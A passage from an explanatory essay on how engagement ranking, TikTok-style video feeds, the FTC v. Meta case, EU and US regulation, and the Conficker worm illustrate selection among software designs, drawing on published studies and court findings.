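Another proposal was to remove the extra weight given to posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health in spring 2020. According to the Journal, Zuckerberg resisted going further because he feared people would engage less.

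### What engagement ranking adds to a feed

The documents don't establish how much of the anger came from the ranking. People choose which accounts to follow, and someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts however the feed is ordered.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) controlled for this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* by comparing two feeds for the same person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order.

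Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average tweet in the engagement feed was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. For political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. The engagement feed also contained more hostility towards people's political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations), and its tweets left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17).

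Participants also rated whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They rated the engagement feed slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Engagement ranking therefore selected political tweets that people wanted less, even though Twitter's own tests had shown that it makes people spend more time on the site.

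Milli and colleagues built a feed based on people's stated wishes by taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of the less hostile tweet, they avoided most of this side effect. The experiment gives little evidence of how such a feed would work with a platform's whole stock of posts, because each feed drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them already picked for engagement.

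A field experiment on Bluesky, which lets outsiders write their own feeds, found amplification in the same direction over a longer period. According to Kellogg Insight, William Brady and his colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, to imitate X and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the second was chronological. The third reduced the influence of extreme users, partly by moving down posts from people who post unusually often.

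Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research. It also made users worse at judging what was normal in their network. The researchers wrote this ranking themselves, so its effects may not exactly match those of the code at X or Meta. Together with Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter's real ranking, the result is good evidence that engagement ranking can amplify anger and outrage beyond what users would see from their choice of accounts alone.

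### Hostility as a correlated trait

Facebook's ranking formula gave posts points for comments, reshares and reactions, but none for hostility itself. The ranking still selects directly for hostility among posts, because an insult that provokes comments helps a post succeed. Hostility is a correlated trait only when the selection is among versions of the formula, because the company keeps the version that brings more interactions and gets a more hostile feed with it, even though no manager asked for one.

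*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Users reported their own values, such as tradition and caring for others, and a language model labeled the values expressed in the posts available to them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the values in posts from accounts they followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with their own. The values that X's ranking was more likely to promote from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

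People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well. Their replies matched much less well, and among Democrats the correlation between replies and values was slightly negative, as we would expect if people often reply to argue. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so an algorithm trained on replies could learn to show people posts they object to. This explanation fits the data, but Epstein and colleagues did not test it experimentally, and their data on individual behaviour contain only 961 responses from 149 people.

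The evidence is mixed on whether hostility itself increases engagement. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that political posts on X drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If so, hostility could spread simply because it often occurs in political posts. But *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others as causal evidence that toxic content increases engagement. The two findings may be compatible, since Piccardi and colleagues studied a narrower category, political posts that combine several kinds of partisan or antidemocratic hostility.

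If a trait is correlated with engagement but doesn't cause it, a company can remove the trait without losing engagement. Facebook's experience with the angry reaction suggests that this is possible, at least for that signal.

### Whether the ranking changes people's views

Academics and Meta collaborated on the largest experiments on this question during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. From late September to late December, randomly chosen participants saw their feeds in reverse chronological order, while the others kept the usual algorithm.

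The chronological feed made political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources more common on both services, and made uncivil posts rarer on Facebook. The researchers found no significant effect on polarization or other political attitudes, and concluded that algorithms may not be the root cause of growing polarization.

A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the participants who kept the usual algorithm had an unusually restrained version of it. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using a different set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day.

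Guess and colleagues reported that this share was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures had lowered it by 24% throughout the experiment and had no effect on the chronological feed, the normal algorithm's share would have been only about 22% lower. The figure is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the measures were in place for only part of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge in election misinformation might have affected their estimate.

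*Science* published the objection alongside an editorial, Thorp and Vinson's *Context matters in social media* (2024). According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Slashdot, the editors wanted to attach a more prominent caveat to the paper's conclusions. Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Their experiment is still a valid comparison with Facebook as it was in late 2020, but it is weaker evidence about Facebook in ordinary times.

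The null result may also have another cause, one that would apply even without the emergency measures. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before, so the experiment measured the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

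Switching the algorithmic feed on made people's opinions on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index, while switching it off had no comparable effect. People who tried the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, whom they would have continued to see in a chronological feed. Their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

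A chronological feed can therefore still reflect the effects of an algorithm that is no longer running. This makes it an imperfect baseline for Guess and colleagues' experiment and for Milli and colleagues' audit, which may understate the ranking's long-term effects. However, the researchers could not rule out that people who had chosen the chronological feed simply react differently from those who had not.

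Neither switch affected dislike of the opposing party, which researchers call affective polarization. Two other experiments did change it, by moving particular kinds of posts instead of replacing the whole ranking. The first was *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025). During the 2024 campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that left their feeds unchanged for three days, then reordered them for a week. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight kinds of hostility, such as partisan animosity and support for partisan violence.

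In one part of the study, which had 727 participants, people whose feeds had hostile posts moved far down ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other part, which had 529 participants, people shown additional hostile posts ended up 2.48 degrees colder than their control group. Both estimates are uncertain, and the true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large. But the estimated effects were similar in size and opposite in direction, as we would expect if the posts caused them.

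Stray and colleagues used a similar extension in a much larger experiment from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 Facebook, Reddit and X users to keep their normal feeds or see one of five alternative rankings. Two favoured posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. Two others replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes or were likely to appeal to both parties. The fifth added news from reliable sources.

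Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on support for political violence, empathy with opponents or knowledge of the news.

These results are more compatible with the null findings than they seem. Switching from an algorithmic to a chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds political and untrustworthy ones, and these effects may cancel out. Moving only the hostile posts avoids this. Even so, a few weeks or months of a better feed changed attitudes only slightly.

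### What a service loses by restraint

If engagement ranking keeps people on a service, a company that drops it while its rivals keep it should lose some of its users' time. Guess and colleagues' experiment is the clearest evidence that this happens. Participants with the normal algorithm spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the chronological feed reduced time on Facebook by about 21%. It also reduced time on Instagram. Fortune (2023) reports that participants spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites instead.

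That figure measures the loss from giving up personalised ranking entirely, including its useful parts. A chronological feed, for example, puts a friend's wedding photos below everything posted since. The targeted experiments suggest that the loss is much smaller when a platform removes hostile posts but keeps the rest of the ranking.

The earlier version of Piccardi and colleagues' paper reported no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. According to ScienceBlog, the published version found that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall, but responded slightly more often to the posts they saw. There was probably a small loss in overall engagement, near the limit of what a one-week experiment with 1,256 people could detect.

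Stray and colleagues tested more people for longer, and their results differed between services. Their rankings reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. They infer that some services could become better for society without losing engagement. The increase on X suggests that its existing ranking did not maximize the time people spent there. If so, a new ranking can be better for society and also increase engagement, at least until the company finds one that keeps people on the service longer.

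That result calls for caution, partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the ranking that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. People might tolerate this for six months in a paid study but leave a service that did it permanently. The Bluesky experiment was more encouraging. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the feed that gave extreme users less influence reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. However, people who enjoy a platform just as much may still spend less time on it, and Bluesky's users may have chosen it because they wanted something different from X.

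All these experiments changed participants' feeds on one service or a few while rivals carried on as usual, so none shows what would happen if every service changed at once. If TikTok had also become chronological in 2020, the time participants moved there from Facebook might have stayed on Facebook, or they might have spent it offline. An agreement or law that applied to all services could therefore reduce the time spent on each by less than the 21% that Facebook lost on its own, but this is a guess.

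The experiments also changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users. If Facebook changed everyone's feed, people might post less because their friends were online less, which would increase the loss. But creators might adapt by making posts that did well under the new ranking, which could reduce the loss.

Managers evidently believe that restraint hurts growth. Facebook withdrew its emergency measures after the 2020 election, and Bagchi and colleagues note that some employees attributed this to the company's interest in growth. Together with Zuckerberg's reluctance to change how the feed treated reshares, this suggests that expected losses influence which version of the ranking the company keeps. It does not show that the losses would have been large. Facebook's staff also expected a trade-off from giving the angry reaction less weight, and there was none.

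Losing users' time also doesn't necessarily put a service out of business. If two services each have half of all users' time, and one gives up engagement ranking and loses 21% of its time to the other, its share falls from 50% to 39.5%. It can stay at that level as long as people's habits don't change. Competition would eliminate the service only if the loss continued, for example because lower advertising revenue left it with less money to improve its product, or because each person who left gave their friends a reason to follow. A three-month experiment on individual users cannot detect either process.

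## TikTok's feed and its copies at Instagram, Facebook and YouTube

When a whole service gains an advantage, its rivals may copy it, as happened after TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018. TikTok's main feed consists of short videos that an algorithm picks for each user, regardless of who posted them. By 2021 Instagram, Facebook and YouTube had all added similar feeds.

A lawsuit made much of the evidence about this change public. In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, accused Meta of holding a monopoly in apps for keeping up with friends and family, and of protecting it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta answered that it competed with TikTok and YouTube, and supported this with internal tests, old emails and new experiments. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. Most of what follows comes from his opinion, *Federal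 Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

### A feed that does not need friends

Facebook and Instagram began with a social graph, a map of who is connected to whom, and mainly showed people posts from their friends. TikTok relies on a content graph, a map of the topics that interest each user. The algorithm behind its For You feed searches the app's videos, analyses what the user has done and predicts which video they will most want to see next. According to the court, people spend more than 70% of their time on TikTok in this feed.

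YouTube had spent years predicting what people would watch before TikTok appeared. TikTok's novelty was to make such predictions the centre of an app that also let people follow, comment and send messages. Its algorithm could choose from millions of videos instead of whatever a user's friends had posted that day, and a newcomer could enjoy the app without knowing anyone on it. A rival to Facebook therefore no longer had to persuade whole groups of friends to move together.

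Meta added Reels, its version of TikTok's feed, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. YouTube brought Shorts to the United States in March 2021, and Snapchat launched a similar feature, Spotlight. TikTok told Australian regulators that videos on TikTok, Reels and Shorts were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable". Creators often post the same video to all of these apps.

By January 2025, Americans were spending 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time viewing content from friends. The court found that these shares had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram in two years, which implies they were about 22% and 11% in early 2023. Over the same two years, the share of time spent on Reels more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram.

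People still used the apps socially, but much of their sharing moved into private messages, which in 2018 already outnumbered posts on Facebook by 63 to 1. The feed, which a recommender controls, had changed from a record of friends' lives into something much closer to television.

### Meta's own tests

The FTC argued that Meta had let its apps get worse by neglecting friends' posts, because people who wanted those posts had nowhere else to go. Users told Meta in surveys that they wanted more posts from friends, but Meta's experiments suggested otherwise.

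In one experiment, Facebook showed some users 20% more content from friends and others 20% less. Time on the app barely changed in either group. In another, Meta gave Reels to most Instagram users but withheld it from a control group. The court reports that people with Reels spent 48% more time on Instagram, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that he could think of nothing else that had changed time spent by nearly as much. Facebook ran an equivalent test and got similar results.

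YouTube's engineers, by comparison, looked for improvements of 0.2%. People without Reels spent about 32% less time on Instagram than people with it, a larger drop than the 21% that followed when Facebook gave users a chronological feed. The 32% may overstate how much time a version of Instagram designed without Reels would have lost. Meta had built Reels into almost every part of the app, and creators were making videos for it, so the people without it were using an app with a large piece missing.

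The test of friends' posts is less informative. If friends' posts make up 15% of a feed, raising or lowering that share by a fifth changes it to 18% or 12%, which many people might not notice. An experiment on individual users also cannot show whether people post less when fewer of their friends see their posts. Meta's staff blamed the decline on a shortage of posts, and an internal Instagram presentation described the ranking as an unlikely cause. But earlier rankings could have partly caused the shortage.

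Boasberg concluded that Meta was giving its customers what they wanted, whatever they said in surveys. Goodrow made the same assumption at YouTube in 2011, and the company later had to qualify it. The Reels test is excellent evidence about what raises engagement, but it does not show whether people were later glad they had spent the extra time.

### Where people went when they left

Services can compete on engagement only if time lost by one is available to the others. John List, an economist who testified for Meta, ran the most careful test of this. He recruited 6,000 people and tracked how much time they spent on each app on their phones. After four weeks, he randomly assigned them to two groups. For the next four weeks, he paid people in the treatment group $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and paid people in the control group a fixed weekly amount.

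The treatment group cut their use of the app by about two thirds. Leaving aside web browsers, which lead to many different sites, YouTube received the largest share of the freed time, whether people were cutting back on Facebook or on Instagram. Some of this might have been habit, since people already spent a lot of time on YouTube. List therefore divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of the person's phone use before the experiment. An app that had 10% of someone's time and received 27% of the freed time would have a ratio of 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that the two shares were equal, as expected if people were only following habit.

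| App that gained time | When people used Facebook less | When people used Instagram less |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | n/a |
| Facebook | n/a | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

No other app had a ratio much above 1. The court called this the best single piece of evidence about what people treat as alternatives to Meta's apps. It also helps with identifying which products belong to the same population, which anyone claiming selection has to do. However, List changed the cost of using an app but not its feed, so his results show where people go when they leave, but not what kind of feed makes them leave.

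India's 2020 ban on TikTok provides evidence on a larger scale. To estimate what would have happened without the ban, List combined data from several other countries, weighted so that their use of Meta's apps before the ban matched India's. Nine months after the ban, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook, while time in the comparison group had not changed. Time on Instagram had risen by 150% in India and by about 25% in the comparison group, so Indians were spending about twice as much time there as expected without the ban.

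Of the natural experiments, only this one ran long enough to show lasting habits. It depends on the assumption that nothing else affected India differently in those months. For example, Instagram introduced Reels in the same year, and if Indians got it before people in the comparison countries, Reels would account for some of the increase.

In October 2021 all of Meta's apps went offline for several hours. Use of TikTok rose the most, followed by YouTube. Snapchat, which the FTC considered a much closer rival to Meta's apps, gained less than a third as much as TikTok. Reels was still new, so people had mostly lost their friends' posts, and many replaced them with strangers' videos. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, the court reports, Americans spent 58% or 72% more time on Instagram and 10% or 12% more on Facebook than on earlier weekends,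 depending on the measure.

People may behave differently during a short outage than if an app closed for good, because they expect it to return. But together with the Indian figures and List's experiment, the outages are strong evidence that the large services compete for the same hours of people's day.

### Evidence from a legal defence

Meta had a strong interest in these findings, because evidence that people easily left its apps made it look less like a monopolist. Its experts produced most of the formal analysis, and the FTC offered no measurements of where people went when they left.

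The FTC raised a more general objection to this kind of evidence, known as the Cellophane fallacy. A monopolist raises its price until some customers would rather switch to poor substitutes. Those substitutes then look like serious competition, although few people would choose them if the monopolist charged a fair price. Facebook and Instagram are free, but the FTC argued that Meta had made them worse by filling them with advertisements, which had the same effect as raising a price. The court replied that people hardly reacted to advertisements. When Facebook removed all advertisements for a small group of users, those users spent only 7% more time on it. The objection also doesn't apply to outages, which make the whole app unavailable rather than slightly worse.

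The FTC also objected that Meta operated in two markets, so Reels might compete with TikTok while friends' posts had no substitute. It compared Meta to a town's only supermarket, which would compete with pet shops if it started selling pet food but would still have a monopoly on groceries. But people were already leaving Meta's apps for TikTok before Reels existed, and Instagram users who received Reels spent less time in their ordinary feed. Strangers' videos could therefore replace friends' posts, even though the two are very different.

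The FTC also claimed that Meta exploited people who care especially about their friends' posts by showing them more advertisements. Boasberg found no consistent link between the amount of friends' content in a part of the app and the number of advertisements there. He gave little weight to surveys in which people described Facebook as a place for friends and TikTok as entertainment, because the answers were mixed and many of the surveys were old.

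In 2025, Boasberg had to decide whether Meta was a monopolist. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Key Excerpts* that the FTC was considering its options after the ruling. To support a claim about selection, it is enough that a popular new feed can take substantial time from older ones, and the FTC accepted that this might be true of short videos. The strongest evidence is what Meta did before the trial. In 2021, its staff estimated that Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok were using Facebook 17% to 26% less because of it. Meta spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024 alone, which would be hard to explain if it had not been worried about losing users.

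### Selection or imitation

Economists were arguing about cases like this long before social media. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that managers cannot know in advance which decision will bring the most profit, and that economists don't need to assume they do. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon only the people on that road would still be driving, whatever their reasons for taking it. Similarly, the firms that happen to make a profit stay in business. In Alchian's comparison with biology, innovation corresponds to mutation and imitation to heredity.

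Edith Penrose objected in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952) that the comparison leaves out what matters most in human affairs. People in firms have reasons for their decisions, can foresee some of the results, and can change their environment as well as adapt to it. An account that ignores their motives may correctly predict what happens without explaining why.

Much of the TikTok case fits Penrose's view, because Meta's decisions were not random variation. The court found that Meta copied TikTok deliberately, to keep users from leaving. Meta's executives discussed TikTok weekly, and Mosseri had to report on its growth at monthly leadership dinners. Copying the feed required a large AI model, a new video player and a way to attract creators. It also reduced revenue at first, because Reels carried fewer advertisements than the rest of Meta's apps. TikTok estimated that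 this cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022.

But Alchian's view explains why Meta copied TikTok when it did. TikTok's design ran counter to Facebook's 2018 turn towards personal connections, and Meta adopted it only after TikTok had shown that it worked. Meta's managers had not foreseen that success, though they acted with foresight once they had it to follow. Mosseri called the effect of Reels on Instagram "insane", which suggests that even the people who ordered the copy had not predicted how well it would do.

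The two views also differ on how the population changed. If the short-video feed spread because apps without it died out, most of the change should come from audiences moving between apps, whereas if firms copied it, most should come from changes within apps. The Price equation separates these two parts, and both can be roughly calculated from the trial figures.

Experts for the two sides put Meta's share of people's time at 58% in 2022 and 54% in 2025, in a market that includes TikTok and Snapchat but not YouTube. If friends' content fell from 22% to 17% of time on all of Meta's apps, as it did on Facebook, and stayed at 1% elsewhere, the share of time TikTok users spend in its Friends tab, then it fell from 13.2% to 9.6% of time across the market. Of this drop of about 3.5 points, audiences moving away from Meta's apps account for 0.8 and the change within those apps for 2.7, or about three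 quarters. With Instagram's figures instead of Facebook's, the change within Meta's apps accounts for more than four fifths.

The split looks different over the whole period since 2018, during which TikTok grew from almost nothing. Suppose Meta's apps started with all of the time spent in this market, and half of that time went to friends' content. If they ended with 54% of the market's time, and 17% of that went to friends' content, people moving to other apps would account for slightly more than half of the decline in the share of time spent on friends' content. This estimate exaggerates the effect of moving, because Snapchat already had some of the time in 2018 and also shows friends' content. Still, sorting among apps was probably substantial while TikTok was growing fastest, and change within apps became more important after the others copied its feed.

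These changes did not require any large service to disappear. Facebook still had 240 million American users a month at the time of the trial, but losing some of its audience was enough to make its managers change the product. The audience's movement between apps therefore helped cause the changes within them. In the Price equation, these are separate terms, and the equation cannot show that one led to the other.

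If the unit is the feature instead of the app, the short-video feed spread by something like selection. It went from one large American service to at least five in about three years, and Meta's test showed a large gain from having it. Other copied features did less well. TikTok tried to build a social graph like Facebook's, but fewer than 10% of its users import their contacts. Companies seem to copy each other's features freely, and users then decide which copies become important. But TikTok's Friends tab still exists even though users spend a tiny share of their time there, so an unsuccessful feature can survive if it costs little to keep.

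This is also the best evidence so far that competition can force a company to change its product. Meta gave up revenue and rebuilt its two largest apps because another company's feed was taking its users, whereas YouTube's managers chose watch time without an obvious rival pushing them towards it. Meta's managers still decided which versions to keep, as breeders do, but they did not choose the competition that made a feed of friends' posts less successful, and they could not stop it.

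### What else pushed feeds towards video

TikTok was only one of six causes the court identified. The share of Americans with a smartphone rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% by 2024. Mobile data became faster and cheaper, so people could watch videos anywhere. Better AI made it possible to find an interesting video among billions. Friend lists became outdated, as people kept seeing posts from acquaintances they had not met for ten years. People also came to prefer group chats to posting in public, which left fewer friends' posts to show.

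Some of these changes would probably have moved every service towards video even if TikTok had never existed. In 2018, before Reels existed and before most Americans had heard of TikTok, a 90-minute YouTube outage raised time spent on Facebook by 7%, which helped convince Meta to invest billions in video. Phones and cheap data therefore explain much of the growth of video in general.

Improvements in phones and mobile networks explain less convincingly why the change took the form it did. They came gradually over more than a decade, but three companies launched nearly identical feeds within about a year of each other, soon after TikTok became popular. TikTok's executives described Reels as a copy, and Meta's internal documents treated TikTok as a threat. It is also hard to attribute the rapid decline in friends' content between 2023 and 2025 to the spread of smartphones, since nearly everyone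 who wanted one already had one.

The decline in public posting is harder to separate from TikTok's influence. If friends post less, a platform has to fill its feed with something else, and strangers' videos are the obvious choice. Posting a holiday photo then becomes less rewarding if those videos fill the feed. The court thought the change in habits was partly a cause and partly a result of the other changes. India has had no TikTok since 2020, so a similar decline in friends' content there would suggest that the decline does not depend on TikTok's continued presence. However, the figures presented at the trial show how long Indians used Facebook and Instagram, but not what they watched.

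### How law changes what pays

Until recently, a feed that held people's attention longer brought in more advertising and had few legal costs. Regulators and courts in Europe and the United States have begun to change that, especially for young users.

The European Union's Digital Services Act allows the European Commission to fine a large platform up to 6% of its global annual turnover. In February 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive. It objected to features such as infinite scroll, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission made similar findings against Meta (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *EU: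 Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026), the Commission told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face fines of up to $12 billion.

On 6 November the European Commission addressed the recommender itself. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explains that the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that officials deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. The officials argued that the harm came from repetition. If they are right, checking videos one at a time could not reveal the harm, because it is a trait of the feed rather than of any post.

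The Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations on what users say they want, instead of on signals such as how long they watch. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). All of these findings are preliminary, and the companies can challenge them before the Commission decides.

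American cases have gone further. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that on 25 March a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user, one day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico. The Los Angeles judge let the $6 million award stand, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Before a second trial could begin, YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled, and the plaintiff then dropped his claim against Meta, according to Constantin's *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (2026).

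In August, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for much larger sums and agreed to change how young people use Instagram and Facebook, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) puts the total at up to $18 billion, while *Meta to Undergo Facebook, Instagram Overhaul as Part of Settlement* (2026) gives $16.68 billion for California and 28 other states, subject to approval. New Mexico did not take part because it had already won a $375 million penalty from a jury. In August, the judge there added $567 million and ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month.

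These penalties are large enough to matter. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025, and 6% of that would be about $11 billion. By TikTok's estimate, Meta gave up a similar share of its advertising revenue in 2022 to move people to Reels. Meta accepted that loss because it expected to lose more by not copying TikTok. A single fine of the same size might therefore not persuade a company to abandon its most successful feed, unless it expected to be fined again.

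Rules about design affect selection more directly than fines do. Under a limit of 90 hours a month, or three hours a day, a feed gains no advantage from keeping a teenager on it for a fourth hour. But the New Mexico order applies only to Meta, and List's experiment suggests that many teenagers who reach the limit will open TikTok or YouTube. When several attorneys general settled with Meta, they called the problem industry-wide and urged other companies to adopt similar measures.

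A law that covers every service removes much of the disadvantage of going first. In September the Commission proposed one, the KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Because the law would still allow engagement signals in combination with others, YouTube, which has combined watch time with surveys for about ten years, might comply without changing much. A company could also add a survey to its formula but give it very little weight, and the versions that held children longest would still usually win.

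## Conficker and PlugX: worms that outlasted the people who ran them

A worm, unlike a feed, can keep running without an operator. Worms that have done so for years are therefore a good place to look for ecosystem selection in software.

The best-known early worms spread quickly and never changed. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm in November 1988. Within about a day it reached an estimated 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. In January 2003, Slammer infected most of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Each worm spread as a single version, so selection among variants does not explain their speed.

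### How an unchanging worm can last

Researchers often describe worms with models from the study of infectious disease. One of the simplest is

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

- N is the number of machines the worm could infect, I is the number infected now, and dI/dt is the rate at which I changes per day.
- β is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per day if all the others were clean.
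- 1 − I/N is the share of machines still clean. It shrinks as the worm spreads, which slows new infections.
- γ is the rate at which owners clean infected machines. A cleaned machine can catch the worm again.

If β is 0.5 and γ is 0.1, the number of infections doubles about every 1.7 days while infections are rare. Growth stops when owners remove infections as fast as new ones occur, which happens when β(1 − I/N) = γ. The infected share is then 1 − γ/β, or 80%. A worm that starts on one machine in 10,000 comes within a percentage point of that level in about 33 days. It stays there because the worm infects as many machines each day as owners clean, 8% of the total.

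If owners clean their machines faster, so that γ is 0.6, removals exceed new infections even when almost every machine is clean. The number of infections then halves at least every seven days, and the worm dies out.

The equation has no term for change in the worm itself. A program that never changes can last indefinitely if γ stays below β, so a long life is not evidence that a program has evolved. The Price equation supports the same conclusion, because both of its terms are zero when all copies have identical traits and keep them, however many copies there are.

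### Conficker's author and the defenders

Conficker appeared on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released an update that protected Windows computers against it. By late December the worm had infected between 1 and 1.5 million machines. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history based on interviews with 15 people who fought the worm, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the update in January.

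Each day, infected machines checked a new list of 250 web addresses for instructions. The author could reach the machines by owning any one of those addresses, so defenders had to block them all. Much of the contest that followed was over these addresses.

| Date | Side | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2008 | Author | Releases version A |
| December and January | Defenders | Begin registering some of the addresses themselves |
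| 29 December 2008 | Author | Releases version B, which spreads faster |
| 11 January 2009 | Defenders | Microsoft offers a tool that removes the early versions |
| 12 February | Defenders | Announce a joint working group, with every address for the next ten days already blocked |
| Mid-February | Author | Releases version B++, which can receive updates without the addresses |
| Late February | Author | Releases version C, which will use a list of 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April |
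| March | Defenders | Ask address registries in more than 100 countries to help block the new list |
| 7 April | Author | Releases version E, which promotes fake antivirus software and removes itself on 3 May |

The working group was a volunteer effort by Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics, the firms that run internet addresses, and ICANN, the body that coordinates those addresses worldwide. Its blocking mostly worked, but it missed two addresses in March. The worm's author still converted nearly a million machines from the older versions to version C. Nothing happened on 1 April, although newspapers and television had led people to expect a catastrophe.

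Several of the changes were responses to what the defenders had done. Version A relied on a file from an outside website, and after researchers cut off access to it, version B carried its own copy. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, quotes analysts who called version C "a direct retort" to the blocking of addresses. Within five months Conficker had become much harder to contain.

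That was adaptation only in a loose sense. Each new version fixed a particular problem, which is what we would expect from design, and the author does not seem to have released a range of variants and kept the most successful. Nobody has publicly identified the author, who may have been a group, so we cannot know how many versions were written but never released.

Estimates of how many machines the worm infected varied widely. A researcher at the security company F-Secure put the peak at 15 million. Others thought this too high, but nearly everyone the Rendon Group consulted put the number above five million. Piscitello cites an estimate of about seven million for October 2009.

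### What happened when the writing stopped

The author's last known action was to release version E. A year later Prince (2010), in *Conficker*, quoted F-Secure's Mikko Hypponen calling the worm a "headless botnet". In 2011 the FBI and police in other countries arrested several people connected with the fake antivirus business, but by then no new version of the worm had appeared for about two years.

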